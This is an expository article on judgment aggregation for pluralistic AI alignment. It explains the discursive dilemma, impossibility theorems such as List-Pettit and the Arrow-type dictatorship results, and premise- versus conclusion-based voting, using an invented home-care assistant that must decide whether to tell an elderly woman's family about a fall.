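# Combining the judgments of many modeled stakeholders in one AI decision

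## Modeled stakeholders, their judgments and the conflict between majority votes

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI systems that serve people whose values differ. In one family of proposals, the system contains models of the people its decisions affect, consults those models before it acts, and combines their answers into one decision. When the models answer connected yes-or-no questions, combining the answers is a problem of judgment aggregation, a branch of social choice theory (the study of how groups decide). Work in that field began with the observation that a majority of a group can accept each reason for an action while a majority rejects the action, even though no member has contradicted herself.

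### Consulting people who are not there

A stakeholder is anyone a decision affects, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) includes those affected only indirectly. A modeled stakeholder is an AI system's representation of such a person or group, used to supply their likely judgments. The reasons for using a stand-in are mostly practical. An artificial agent may have to reason in real time, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out, so it cannot always message everyone and wait for replies. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, add that people cannot attend every discussion that concerns them, that they would need training before discussing some technical topics, and that companies and governments hold relevant information they cannot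 readily share.

The simplest way to build a stand-in is to prompt a language model to answer as a particular person. In the system that Anthis and colleagues tested, an AI agent interviews someone about a policy question and then speaks for that person in a written discussion with other agents, while a separate model drafts the policy and keeps revising it. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, fine-tuned language models for the role, training them further on suitable examples. They judge a representative by whether it leads the group's decision procedure to the result that the person's own participation would have produced.

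A developer can also fit a statistical model to a person's past answers. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used online comments that many people had labeled for toxicity to train a system that predicts how each labeler would rate a new comment. The system's operator chooses which kinds of people sit on a jury, and the system predicts each juror's verdict and combines the verdicts. When 18 online community moderators composed their own juries, the classification changed on 14% of the comments. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses choices between pairs of outputs. Her method learns a small set of scoring functions, *V*, shared by the whole population, and a short list of weights, *w*, for each person, whose scores are then *wV*. With *V* fixed, adding a new person requires estimating only *w*, which earlier work she cites did with as few as ten comparisons.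 When a decision is needed, each person's fitted model ranks the candidate outputs, and a voting rule picks the winner.

The third kind of stand-in uses explicit symbolic rules instead of a learned model. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, store each party's norms as such rules. Their example is a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room and must choose whether to do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The family's rules, the manufacturer's and the law's require different actions.

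Jury learning, Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, pluralistic agents and the smart-home architecture Jiminy all represent the parties separately and combine their views later, though they have little else in common. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form. Given a request, the system generates many candidate responses and many simulated evaluators who resemble the stakeholder population, then returns the response that wins the evaluators' vote.

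Systems differ in what they collect from their modeled people. Jury learning collects a verdict on a single question and Freedman's juries collect rankings, while Jiminy also collects reasons. A system can detect the conflict between majorities only if it collects judgments on both the reasons and the action. If it collects judgments on the action alone, the people it models still have reasons, and those may conflict in the same way. Conitzer and colleagues warn that naive aggregation can lead to logically inconsistent conclusions. Beyond such warnings, how the theory applies to modeled stakeholders is largely inferred from results about courts, committees and panels.

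### Judgments and preferences

A judgment accepts or rejects a proposition, whereas a preference ranks options. The distinction goes back to *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986), a study of why appeals courts have several judges rather than one. Kornhauser and Sager call a preference "limited and sovereign" because it concerns only the speaker's own values and advantage, and the speaker has the last word on it. If one diner prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is mistaken. But if one believes meat is healthier and the other believes fish is, at least one is wrong, and each has some reason to reconsider.

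Agreed criteria are enough for this, as with the score in a street basketball game, so it does not require a grand theory of truth. Kornhauser and Sager also consider the skeptic who thinks that value judgments are ultimately preferences. They reply that even on that view, a person who starts from some arbitrary value can be right or wrong about what follows from it.

Judgments and preferences are easy to confuse in AI work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, people pick the output that best meets some criterion such as helpfulness. Conitzer and colleagues observe that these choices are judgments, though the field usually calls them preferences. A developer's wording can also determine which of the two a modeled person gives. If a patient is asked "Would you rather your daughter did not hear about this?", the answer is a preference,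 and nobody else can correct it. If the question is "Would telling her respect the privacy you asked for?", the answer is a judgment, which the daughter or a doctor may dispute.

### A fall at home

In an invented case, an AI home-care assistant detects that the elderly woman it looks after has fallen. She is back on her feet, and the assistant must decide whether to tell her family. It consults models of three people: the woman (the user), her daughter and her doctor. The decision involves three propositions.

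- *p*: the fall signals a serious health risk.
- *q*: telling the family respects the privacy she asked for.
- *r*: tell the family.

All three people agree that the assistant should tell the family if the fall is serious and telling them respects her privacy, and otherwise should not. In symbols, *r* if and only if *p* and *q*. This rule is called the connection rule. The premises, *p* and *q*, determine the conclusion, *r*, which settles what to do. The agenda is the set of propositions put to the stakeholders, together with their negations. Here it consists of *p*, not-*p*, *q*, not-*q*, *r* and not-*r*.

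The modeled daughter thinks the fall is serious and that her mother's request for privacy covered daily life but not emergencies, so she accepts *p*, *q* and *r*. The modeled user agrees about the danger, but she meant her request to cover this emergency too, so she accepts *p*, rejects *q* and therefore rejects *r*. The modeled doctor interprets the request as the daughter does but thinks the fall was an ordinary stumble, so he or she accepts *q* and rejects *p* and *r*. A person's judgment set consists of all the propositions on the agenda that the person accepts. For example, the user's is *p*, not-*q*, not-*r*. All three sets are complete, because each includes an answer to every question, and all are consistent with the connection rule.

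A profile is the list of everyone's judgment sets in one case. An aggregation rule is a function that turns each profile into one collective judgment set. The most obvious rule is a separate majority vote on each proposition.

| Modeled stakeholder | *p*: serious health risk | *q*: respects her privacy | *r*: tell the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | yes | yes | yes |
| User | yes | no | no |
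| Doctor | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The bottom row breaks the connection rule that all three people accept. An assistant that adopted that row would hold that the fall is serious, that a call respects the user's privacy, that these two facts together mean it should call, and that it should not call.

The assistant could avoid this conflict by taking votes on fewer propositions. Under the premise-based procedure, it takes majority votes on *p* and *q* and derives the conclusion, so it calls the family. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it takes a majority vote on *r* alone and does not call. The two procedures lead to opposite actions even though the people and their opinions are the same.

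In the table, the daughter and the user form the majority for *p*, and the daughter and the doctor form the majority for *q*. Only the daughter accepts both, so *r* has no majority. Under an "and" rule, any majority that accepted *r* would also accept *p* and *q*. So whenever the two procedures disagree in a case of this form, the assistant acts under the premise-based procedure and holds back under the conclusion-based one. The conflict would remain even if every model matched its person perfectly, which is a separate and difficult requirement.

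### The court case and its generalization

In Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article, a defendant appeals a criminal conviction on the grounds that the confession was coerced and that the jury was improperly selected. Either ground would be enough to reverse the conviction. One judge accepts only the first, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Each ground loses by two votes to one, so a court that votes issue by issue upholds the conviction, although two of its three judges believe that the trial was unfair. Here the connection rule is an "or", and the conflict runs the other way from the home-care case, with majorities rejecting every reason but accepting the conclusion. Kornhauser and Sager found the issue-by-issue result unfair to the defendant but saw some merit in it, because judges who agree on a rationale can more easily treat similar cases alike.

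Textbooks usually give a different example, which Grossi and Pigozzi's *Judgment Aggregation* traces to Kornhauser and Sager's later article, *The One and the Many* (1993). A defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge affirms both points and each of the others affirms only one, exactly as in the home-care table. Lawyers call the result the doctrinal paradox. *The One and the Many* proposes that the judges discuss the matter and take a "metavote" on which procedure to use, and it does not endorse either procedure in general.

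Others had come across the problem much earlier. Grossi and Pigozzi list the mathematician Poisson in 1837, the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921, and Guilbaud, who gave a logical reading of preference aggregation in 1952.

The philosopher Philip Pettit observed in 2001 that the problem is not specific to law. He called it the discursive dilemma: each individual's judgments are consistent, but the majority judgments taken together are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates it with a panel of climate experts judging three claims that are connected by logic rather than by a statute. A majority accepts that atmospheric carbon dioxide will pass a certain level by 2050, a majority accepts that if it does, temperatures will rise by more than 3.5 degrees by 2100, and a majority denies that temperatures will rise by that much.

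Christian List and Pettit then added the connection rule to the agenda as another proposition for the group to vote on. Everyone votes for it in the contract case, so the propositions the group accepts now contradict one another. Grossi and Pigozzi quote the economist Philippe Mongin's observation that this removes the distinction between premises and conclusion, which may oversimplify legal cases but makes a general theory possible. List and Pettit proved the field's first impossibility theorem in this setting.

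Whether the connection rule is fixed in advance or open to dispute makes a practical difference for an AI system, though this is an inference from the theory and not a published finding. The designers of the home-care assistant might write the rule themselves, and the user might reject it. She could hold that even a serious fall and a narrow reading of her earlier request do not permit a call while she is conscious and able to refuse. In the smart-home example of Liao and colleagues, the teenager disputes a similar step, from smoking marijuana to illegal behavior, by arguing that smoking it for a medical purpose does not count as illegal.

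### The same pattern in Condorcet's cycle

A system that collects rankings instead of judgments has the same problem, because majority preferences can run in a circle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose that the home-care assistant has three options after the fall: call the daughter, call the doctor, or wait until morning. The modeled daughter ranks them in that order. The modeled user ranks waiting first, calling her daughter second and calling the doctor last. The modeled doctor ranks calling the doctor first, waiting second and calling the daughter last. Each ranking amounts to a set of judgments about which of two options is better.

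| Modeled stakeholder | Calling the daughter beats calling the doctor | Calling the doctor beats waiting | Calling the daughter beats waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | yes | yes | yes |
| User | yes | no | no |
| Doctor | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each cell has the same answer as in the first table. Transitivity replaces the connection rule and requires anyone who ranks A above B and B above C to also rank A above C. Every individual's ranking again satisfies the requirement, but the majority votes together violate it.

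In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi (2018) identified what these cases share. Any constraint on a person's yes-or-no answers can be written as a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several things to hold. When every person's answers satisfy the constraint, the majority's answers are guaranteed to satisfy it too if and only if it can be written with no more than two things in any clause. The home-care rule needs a clause with three (not-*p*, or not-*q*, or *r*), and so does transitivity.

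Two propositions that both win a majority cannot contradict each other, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. That person accepts both propositions and is consistent. Three majorities need not have any member in common. In the home-care case, the daughter and the user accept *p*, the daughter and the doctor accept *q*, and the user and the doctor accept not-*r*. No single person accepts all three, so the group's judgments can contradict each other even though each person is consistent.

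Majority votes can also conflict when jurors rank options. Most jurors may prefer A to B, most B to C, and most C to A. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. This rule can pick a winner even from such a cycle, but a majority of jurors will have ranked another option above that winner, and the result doesn't show that conflict. Rankings and judgments are also connected in theory, since Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about rankings follows from a more general theorem about judgments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

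### A say in the decision, or evidence about it

Kornhauser and Sager give two examples that show different reasons for consulting several people. In the first, a parent lets three children vote on whether to see a film or play miniature golf, and the votes count simply because the children have a say in the choice. In the second, the organizers of a horse race ask three stewards whether one jockey improperly cut off another. The organizers use the votes as evidence about a fact that does not depend on the stewards.

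Conitzer and colleagues expect that bringing more people into AI alignment will make systems fairer and make feedback more accurate on questions of truth, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important. Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic support for the claim about accuracy. If the members of a group are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above 50%, and they err independently, then the majority is more reliable than any one member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if three such people are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 78% of the time. The independence assumption is fragile, because three modeled stakeholders that all run on one language model could easily share its mistakes. The second and third votes would then add much less accuracy than the theorem implies.

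People seem to care about having a say, apart from whether their views reach the decision-maker. Anthis and colleagues had 746 participants take part in three ways of drawing up a budget for AI safety: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, or giving an interview to a single AI model that then decided alone. Participants rated the single-model process the least fair, even though the model also received their views. Being represented by an agent closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between the single model and direct participation, but most participants still preferred to speak for themselves. The ratings are evidence about perceived legitimacy, not the quality of the budgets, and the other members of each discussion were simulated.

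Modeled people raise a complication that the children and the stewards do not. Kornhauser and Sager call it representation: one group stands in for another, as when a film studio shows two endings to test audiences. They measure success by "fit", how closely the stand-ins' result matches the one the full group would have reached. A program that imitates the daughter carries her say, with no claim to one of its own, and only to the extent that it answers as she would. As a source of evidence, the same program is judged by how well it informs the assistant. If it disagreed with the daughter about the fall because it knew more medicine than she does, it would be more useful as evidence even though it represented her less accurately.

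The two purposes also call for different weights. Equal votes are the natural starting place for giving people a say, but they have no special standing when the purpose is to find the truth, and Kornhauser and Sager remark that an infallible judge ought to be a dictator. Whether the fall signals a serious health risk is mostly a question of evidence, on which the doctor presumably knows most. Whether a call would respect the privacy the user asked for depends heavily on what she meant, and she has the strongest claim to settle that. Suppose, then, that the assistant leaves *p* to the modeled doctor and *q* to the modeled user. The doctor rejects *p* and the user rejects *q*, so the assistant does not call, even though each premise had won a majority. That answer is consistent, but the daughter now has no influence on it, and if the doctor is wrong about the fall, nobody else's vote can correct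 the mistake.

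## What the impossibility theorems rule out

A designer whose home-care assistant contradicted itself under majority voting might try a two-thirds threshold, votes weighted by expertise, or a new rule. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that much of this search will fail. It identifies a few features that majority voting shares with many other rules, and proves that any rule with those features gives an irrational result for some group of rational people.

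### Four conditions on an aggregation rule

The theorem concerns four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states in this form:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts as input every logically possible profile of complete and consistent judgment sets.
- Collective rationality: for every such profile, the collective judgment set is complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: if two profiles contain the same judgment sets and differ only in who holds which, the rule gives both the same collective judgment set.
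- Systematicity: take any two profiles and any two propositions on the agenda. If the people who accept the first proposition in the first profile are exactly those who accept the second proposition in the second profile, then the group accepts the first proposition in the first profile if and only if it accepts the second in the second.

In the home-care case, a stakeholder can hold any one of the four judgment sets that respect the connection rule: accept everything, accept only *p*, accept only *q*, or accept nothing. Three stakeholders therefore have 64 possible profiles, and universal domain requires a result for each one.

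Systematicity combines two requirements, independence and neutrality. Independence requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the individual judgments on that proposition. Neutrality requires this dependence to follow the same pattern for every proposition, including negations. So if the daughter and the user together can get *p* accepted against the doctor's judgment, they can do the same for *q*, *r* or not-*r*.

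Majority voting among an odd number of people meets every condition except the consistency half of collective rationality. List and Pettit note that anonymity and systematicity also allow many other rules, including unanimity, two-thirds majorities and minority rule. They prove that if the agenda contains two logically independent propositions *p* and *q*, the compound "*p* and *q*", and the negations of all three, then no aggregation rule for two or more people satisfies all four conditions. The same holds with "or" or "if ... then" in place of "and". In the home-care agenda, *r* takes the place of "*p* and *q*" because the connection rule makes the two equivalent.

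### The proof

Suppose a rule satisfies all four conditions, and the assistant applies it to the home-care profile. Systematicity makes the assistant's acceptance of a proposition depend only on which people accept it, and anonymity makes it depend only on how many do. The rule is therefore a list of the numbers of supporters at which the assistant accepts a proposition, and the list is the same for every proposition. In the profile, *p*, *q* and not-*r* each have two supporters, and *r* has one.

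If two supporters are enough, the assistant accepts *p*, *q* and not-*r*, which the connection rule forbids. If two are not enough, it accepts none of those three, so completeness requires it to accept their opposites, not-*p*, not-*q* and *r*. It would then call the family about a fall it considers harmless, despite a request for privacy it considers binding, which the connection rule also forbids.

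The argument extends to any larger odd number of stakeholders. Write the number as 2*m* + 1 and divide the people as follows.

| Number of stakeholders | *p* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | no | yes | no |
| *m* − 1 | no | no | no |

Now *p*, *q* and not-*r* each have *m* + 1 supporters (for not-*r*, the sum is 1 + 1 + (*m* − 1)). With 101 stakeholders, that is 51 each. Either 51 is enough for all three or for none, and both results break the connection rule.

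For an even number of people, the proof uses a tie. Suppose half the people accept all three propositions and the other half reject all three. Then *r* and not-*r* have equal support, so the rule must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. Adding a tie-breaker would not help, because a casting vote for the daughter violates anonymity, and a standing default such as "when in doubt, do not call" violates systematicity by treating *r* and not-*r* differently. List and Pettit point out that ties are not the real source of the problem, since the theorem also holds for odd numbers.

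### Unequal votes

Giving up anonymity gains almost nothing, though it may look like the easiest condition to drop because the doctor knows more medicine than the others and the user knows best what she meant. *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation* (Pauly and van Hees, 2006) proves that the impossibility remains even if one asks only that the rule not be a dictatorship, in which the collective judgment set always matches the same person's.

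We can see why by asking which groups of stakeholders can get a proposition accepted, a method that Grossi and Pigozzi use for theorems of this type. A group is winning if the assistant accepts a proposition whenever exactly the members of that group accept it. Under systematicity, the same groups are winning for every proposition. Three facts follow for the home-care agenda.

1. Given any group and the people outside it, exactly one of the two wins. If the group accepts *p*, everyone else accepts not-*p*, and the assistant must accept one of these and not the other.
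2. If two groups win, the people who belong to both of them also form a winning group. Let one group accept *p* and the other accept *q*, so that only the people in both accept *r*. The assistant accepts *p* and *q*, so it must accept *r*.
3. The empty group does not win. If it did, the group of all stakeholders would lose. Let everyone accept *p* and reject *q* and *r*. The assistant would reject *p* and accept *q* and *r*, contrary to the connection rule.

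The people who belong to every winning group form a winning group themselves, by fact 2, so there is at least one of them, by fact 3. If there were two, say the daughter and the user, then by fact 1 either the daughter alone would win or everyone except her would win. The first group leaves out the user and the second leaves out the daughter, so they could not both belong to every winning group. There is therefore exactly one such person. Any group without that person loses, so by fact 1 any group with that person wins, and the assistant accepts whatever that person accepts.

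If votes are weighted so that the doctor has three and the other two stakeholders have two each, any two can still outvote the third, and the home-care profile produces the same contradiction as before. If the doctor has five votes instead, the contradiction disappears because the doctor decides every question alone.

### Three kinds of agenda

Systematicity requires the same level of support for a medical fact, a point about privacy and an action. List and Pettit call it "undeniably a demanding condition". A designer might keep only independence and set a different standard for each question. Whether that helps depends on the agenda. The difficulty with rankings begins when there are three options, whereas with judgments it depends on how the propositions are connected, not on how many there are. The theory relies mainly on three properties of agendas.

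An agenda is non-simple if it contains a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions, meaning that they cannot all be true together, but the rest could be if any one were left out. In the home-care agenda, *p*, *q* and not-*r* form such a set. Unrelated questions make a simple agenda, and so do propositions that differ only in strength, such as "the fall hurt her", "the fall broke a bone" and "the fall broke her hip". Grossi and Pigozzi show that majority voting on a simple agenda always gives a complete and consistent result when the number of voters is odd.

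An agenda is pair-negatable if it has a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when two of its members are replaced by their opposites. The home-care agenda qualifies because replacing *p* and *q* in the set above gives not-*p*, not-*q* and not-*r*, the view of someone who rejects everything. The property fails if the stakeholders must judge whether a motion sensor recorded a fall, whether a camera recorded a fall, and whether the two devices agree. Reversing two of these answers never repairs an inconsistency, because the two reversals cancel out. As a result, with three stakeholders, a rule that accepts a proposition if an odd number of them accept it satisfies all four of List and Pettit's conditions on this agenda. The rule is absurd, since one supporter is enough and two are not. To exclude such rules on agendas of this sort, theorists add monotonicity, the condition that extra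 support never turns a "yes" into a "no".

An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other. One proposition conditionally entails another if it guarantees the other once certain side assumptions are in place. The side assumptions must be compatible with the first proposition and also with the falsity of the second, so that they do not settle the matter by themselves. In the home-care agenda, *p* conditionally entails *r*, with *q* as the side assumption. It also conditionally entails not-*q*, with not-*r* as the side assumption. The home-care agenda is not path-connected. Some chains lead from "yes" answers to "no" answers, but as Grossi and Pigozzi show for "*p* and *q*", none leads from not-*p*, not-*q* or not-*r* back to *p*, *q* or *r*.

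Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, and independently Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman, proved the best-known theorem for agendas with all three properties. On such an agenda, every rule that satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity preservation is a dictatorship. Unanimity preservation means that when everyone holds the same judgment set, the group adopts it. Both proofs build on earlier work by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe.

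The theorem needs only independence because, on a path-connected agenda, a group that can decide one question can decide them all. Suppose that two of three stakeholders can get a proposition accepted when the third rejects it, and that this proposition conditionally entails a second one, together with some side assumptions. Now suppose everyone accepts the side assumptions, the two accept both propositions, and the third rejects both. The collective judgment includes the side assumptions, which are unanimous, and the first proposition, so it must also include the second, which only those two support. By independence, the two can then get the second proposition accepted whenever they alone support it. Following such entailments across the whole agenda shows that the same groups win on every question, and a further argument about these groups shows that one stakeholder is a dictator.

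The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists variants of the theorem that place weaker conditions on the agenda and stronger conditions on the aggregation rule. Each row below also assumes universal domain, collective rationality and unanimity preservation.

| If the agenda is | then only dictatorships satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| non-simple, pair-negatable and path-connected | independence | rankings of three options |
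| non-simple and pair-negatable | systematicity | the home-care agenda |
| path-connected | independence and monotonicity | two devices that may agree |
| non-simple | systematicity and monotonicity | all of the above |

With three or more stakeholders, these agenda properties are necessary as well as sufficient, so if an agenda lacks the properties in a row, some non-dictatorial rule satisfies that row's conditions.

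Arrow's theorem comes from the first row. Its agenda consists of propositions of the form "*x* is better than *y*", with transitivity as the connection rule. Independence then requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. After the fall, the three options are calling the daughter, calling the doctor and waiting. "Daughter over doctor" conditionally entails "daughter over waiting", given "doctor over waiting". "Daughter over waiting" entails "doctor over waiting", given "doctor over daughter". "Doctor over waiting" entails "doctor over daughter", given "waiting over daughter". These three steps lead from a proposition to its opposite, and the same steps with the daughter and the doctor swapped lead back. On the home-care agenda, no chain leads back from a "no" to a "yes". Dietrich and List derive Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties in this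 way, and they conclude that preference aggregation is a special case of judgment aggregation.

### A veto for every stakeholder

The strongest theorem does not apply to the home-care agenda, because the agenda is not path-connected, so a fairly natural rule remains possible. Under this rule, the assistant accepts each of *p*, *q* and *r* if every stakeholder accepts it, and rejects it otherwise. The result is always complete, and it is always consistent because everyone accepts *r* exactly when everyone accepts both *p* and *q*. The rule treats all stakeholders alike, works for all 64 profiles, and decides each question separately.

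It escapes List and Pettit's theorem by violating neutrality, and therefore systematicity. A "yes" to *p* needs three supporters and a "no" needs only one, so each stakeholder can veto any "yes". In the home-care profile, the doctor's dissent defeats *p* and the user's defeats *q*. The assistant concludes that the fall is not serious, that a call would violate the user's privacy, and that it should not call. The first two conclusions go against two-to-one majorities. A presumption against acting can be reasonable when the action is intrusive. A presumption that a fall is harmless is much harder to defend, because one mistaken model would be enough to make the assistant dismiss a real injury.

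Few other rules are also available on an agenda of this form. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama, 2018) describes all the independent and consistent rules that give a "yes" or "no" to every question and can produce either answer on each. Each of these rules has a fixed group and accepts a proposition exactly when everyone in that group accepts it. If the rule must also be anonymous, the group must include everyone.

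Nehama then asks whether tolerating a few failures would allow better rules, and finds that it mostly would not. A rule that is independent and consistent on nearly all profiles either almost always agrees with one of the fixed-group rules or almost always rejects one of the premises. The proof assumes that every consistent opinion is equally likely and that voters form their opinions independently, an assumption Nehama calls "certainly unrealistic". The share of failures it covers also shrinks with the square of the number of voters, so it does not rule out rules that fail more often, such as majority voting.

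The veto rule is also sensitive to wording, and was consistent only because all three propositions happened to be worded in the right direction. Suppose the designer replaces *p* with its opposite, "the fall is harmless", and still has the assistant accept a proposition only when everyone does. All three stakeholders agree that a call respects the user's privacy, but only the doctor thinks the fall is harmless. The assistant therefore rejects "harmless", which means it considers the fall serious, and accepts that a call respects her privacy. But the doctor rejects the call, so the assistant rejects it too, which breaks the connection rule.

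This way out is not available for richer agendas. Grossi and Pigozzi note that the agenda becomes path-connected once the connection rule is one of the propositions, so rejecting one proposition can commit someone to accepting another. Someone who rejects the rule holds that the right action in this case differs from the one the rule prescribes, so if they also think the fall harmless, they must think the assistant should call anyway. Suppose the stakeholders vote on the rule too. The user now grants that the fall is serious and that her request allowed for emergencies, but she holds that nobody should be called while she is conscious and able to refuse.

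| Modeled stakeholder | *p* | *q* | *r* | Connection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| User | yes | yes | no | no |
| Doctor | no | yes | no | yes |
| Accepted only if everyone accepts | no | yes | no | no |

Each stakeholder's row is consistent, but in the last row the assistant contradicts itself. It rejects the connection rule even though it judges the fall harmless and does not call, as that rule prescribes. Changing the thresholds would not help, because the strongest theorem now covers the agenda, and the only independent rules that preserve unanimity are dictatorships.

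### Judgments about what may or must be true

Restricting the modeled judgments to whether a fall *may* or *must* be serious, rather than whether it is, does not remove the difficulty with the home-care agenda. If the assistant should call whenever the fall may be serious and a call would respect the user's privacy, the table of answers can look the same as before.

Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, go further by excluding plain facts from the agenda. Every proposition in their agendas is a claim that something must or may hold, and all of them concern a single underlying fact. They show that the logic of "must" and "may" can by itself create enough connections to force a dictatorship, provided that the rule preserves unanimous acceptance of each proposition and treats acceptance and rejection symmetrically. The propositions nest these expressions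 many times ("it must be that it must be that ..."), and their meaning depends on possible situations arranged in a ring. A home-care assistant would not ask such questions, but the theorem shows that rephrasing every question in terms of possibility does not guarantee consistency. Nagai and Ono also give efficient ways to run non-dictatorial procedures on these agendas. These procedures settle the questions one after another and so give up independence.

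### Whether the conditions bind a designer

The theorems apply to any voters who hold judgments, but the arguments for the conditions usually assume human committees. A designer who builds models of the voters is in a different position, and how far each condition applies to that designer has to be inferred.

List and Pettit describe universal domain as "scarcely contestable", since a procedure should work even when people don't happen to agree in convenient ways. The proof for three stakeholders needs only the home-care profile and its rearrangements among the same people, which make up 6 of the 64 possible profiles. A designer could drop the condition if there were good evidence that real opinions never take this shape. Training the models never to produce it would not justify dropping the condition, because the people would still disagree in that way and the assistant would no longer have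 any record of it. Language models often give less consistent answers than the theorem assumes, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because a rule that fails on consistent inputs still fails when inconsistent ones are added.

Collective rationality requires completeness and consistency. An assistant has to settle *r*, because waiting to decide already means not calling, but it could leave *p* and *q* undecided. Consistency is harder to avoid, especially for a system that keeps its judgments and reuses them. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that votes by majority in January to promise tax cuts and in June to promise higher defense spending, then must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Similarly, a home-care assistant that records a fall as serious on Monday will rely on that record on Tuesday when deciding whether to book a doctor's appointment.

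Anonymity is more appropriate when votes give people a say than when they serve as evidence, but Pauly and van Hees's result shows that the designer gains little by relaxing anonymity alone. Letting the doctor decide *p* and the user decide *q* produces consistent decisions only because the assistant derives *r* from their answers and ignores what anyone thinks about *r*, so it gives up independence as well as anonymity.

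Neutrality is the requirement this designer has the least reason to keep. Calling someone's family against her wishes is hard to undo, so it is easy to justify a higher standard for acting than for holding back. Courts do the same when they presume innocence. But the veto rule shows that relaxing neutrality alone leads to a poor rule on the home-care agenda and to dictatorship on richer ones.

The remaining condition is independence, which the designer has more freedom to relax than a committee does. A main argument for independence is that it protects against strategic voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule is immune to strategic voting if and only if it is both independent and monotonic. This matters a great deal when people vote. A daughter who wants the assistant to call, and who knows that it will derive the decision from *p* and *q*, has a reason to say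 that every stumble is serious. A fitted model of the daughter does not exaggerate in this way unless someone has built it to. The real daughter can still exaggerate in the answers the model is fitted to, but the designer can see every modeled judgment and test how much changing one of them changes the result. Premise-based voting and most other workable procedures give up independence, and for modeled voters it seems the most promising condition to relax.

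### Several majorities, one assistant

One objection to this reasoning is that the contradiction is an illusion, because each of the three majorities in the home-care case is a different pair of people. Nobody expects one pair's beliefs to be consistent with another's, and talking about what "the majority" believes treats the different pairs as a single mind.

The objection is right about opinion polls, since a report of the vote count on each proposition contains no error. It would also be right about an assistant that only displayed those counts. List and Pettit's reply concerns groups that have to act, such as promotion committees, trusts that carry out someone's instructions, and governments bound to a program. Such a group makes one decision and must justify it to its own members or to outsiders. Nehama requires consistency of a company's board for a similar reason, because the board's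 credibility depends on the company behaving coherently as a unit.

An AI system is an even clearer case than a committee, whose members can publish separate opinions. The home-care assistant is a single program that either calls or does not, and the user may ask it why. If it adopts all three majority judgments as its own, the reasons it gives her will support calling, even though it did not call. The designer can avoid this by having the assistant adopt only the majority judgment on *r* and report the others as statistics. But then the assistant has no collective reasons for what it did, and nothing from this decision to apply the next time she falls.

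### Consistency is different from satisfying everyone

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar-sounding but different impossibility claim about pluralistic AI, that no single policy for a language model can be morally aligned with every group. In their model, each group marks each action in each context as acceptable or unacceptable. A policy achieves universal moral alignment if every action it might take is acceptable to every group. They assume that each group's standards are internally consistent, that the groups sometimes disagree, and that the system cannot avoid the problem by refusing to act.

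These assumptions don't quite establish the conclusion. Two groups that disagree about one action may both accept another, which the policy can then take. Alignment is impossible only in a context where no available action is acceptable to everyone. After the fall, that would be the case if the daughter could not accept waiting and the user could not accept any call, but not if both could accept asking the user again in ten minutes.

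Habib and colleagues add that combining the groups' views can produce a policy that satisfies nobody. Suppose each of *N* groups gives its own favorite action a score of 1 and every other action a low score *e*, and a policy chooses among the favorites with equal probability. Each group's average score is then (1 + (*N* − 1)*e*)/*N*. If *e* is 0.1 and every group requires an average of at least 0.5, the policy satisfies both groups when there are two (0.55 each) but none when there are three (0.4 each). This result depends on the equal split, since a policy that always took one group's favorite would satisfy that group completely.

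These arguments do not depend on logical connections between propositions. Two people who disagree about a single action are enough to produce the failure to satisfy everyone that Habib and colleagues describe. Majority judgments, by contrast, can contradict each other only when the questions are logically connected. The remedies also differ, since a dictatorship always gives consistent judgments but does not satisfy people who disagree with the dictator.

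A decision can also satisfy everyone and still contradict the group's majority judgments. List and Pettit describe a company owned by its three employees, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to make this sacrifice if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee thinks a different one of these conditions is false and the other two are true, so all three vote against the sacrifice. Yet each condition has a two-to-one majority in its favor, so the majority judgments on the conditions require the sacrifice that every employee rejects.

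## Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

After the fall, the assistant calls the family if it takes votes on the premises and derives *r* from the results, but not if it takes a vote on *r* alone. Under the premise-based procedure, it never counts anyone's judgment on *r*. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* defines the conclusion-based procedure as one in which the group makes no collective judgment on the premises. An assistant that uses this procedure therefore has no view on whether the fall was serious.

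### What each procedure gives up

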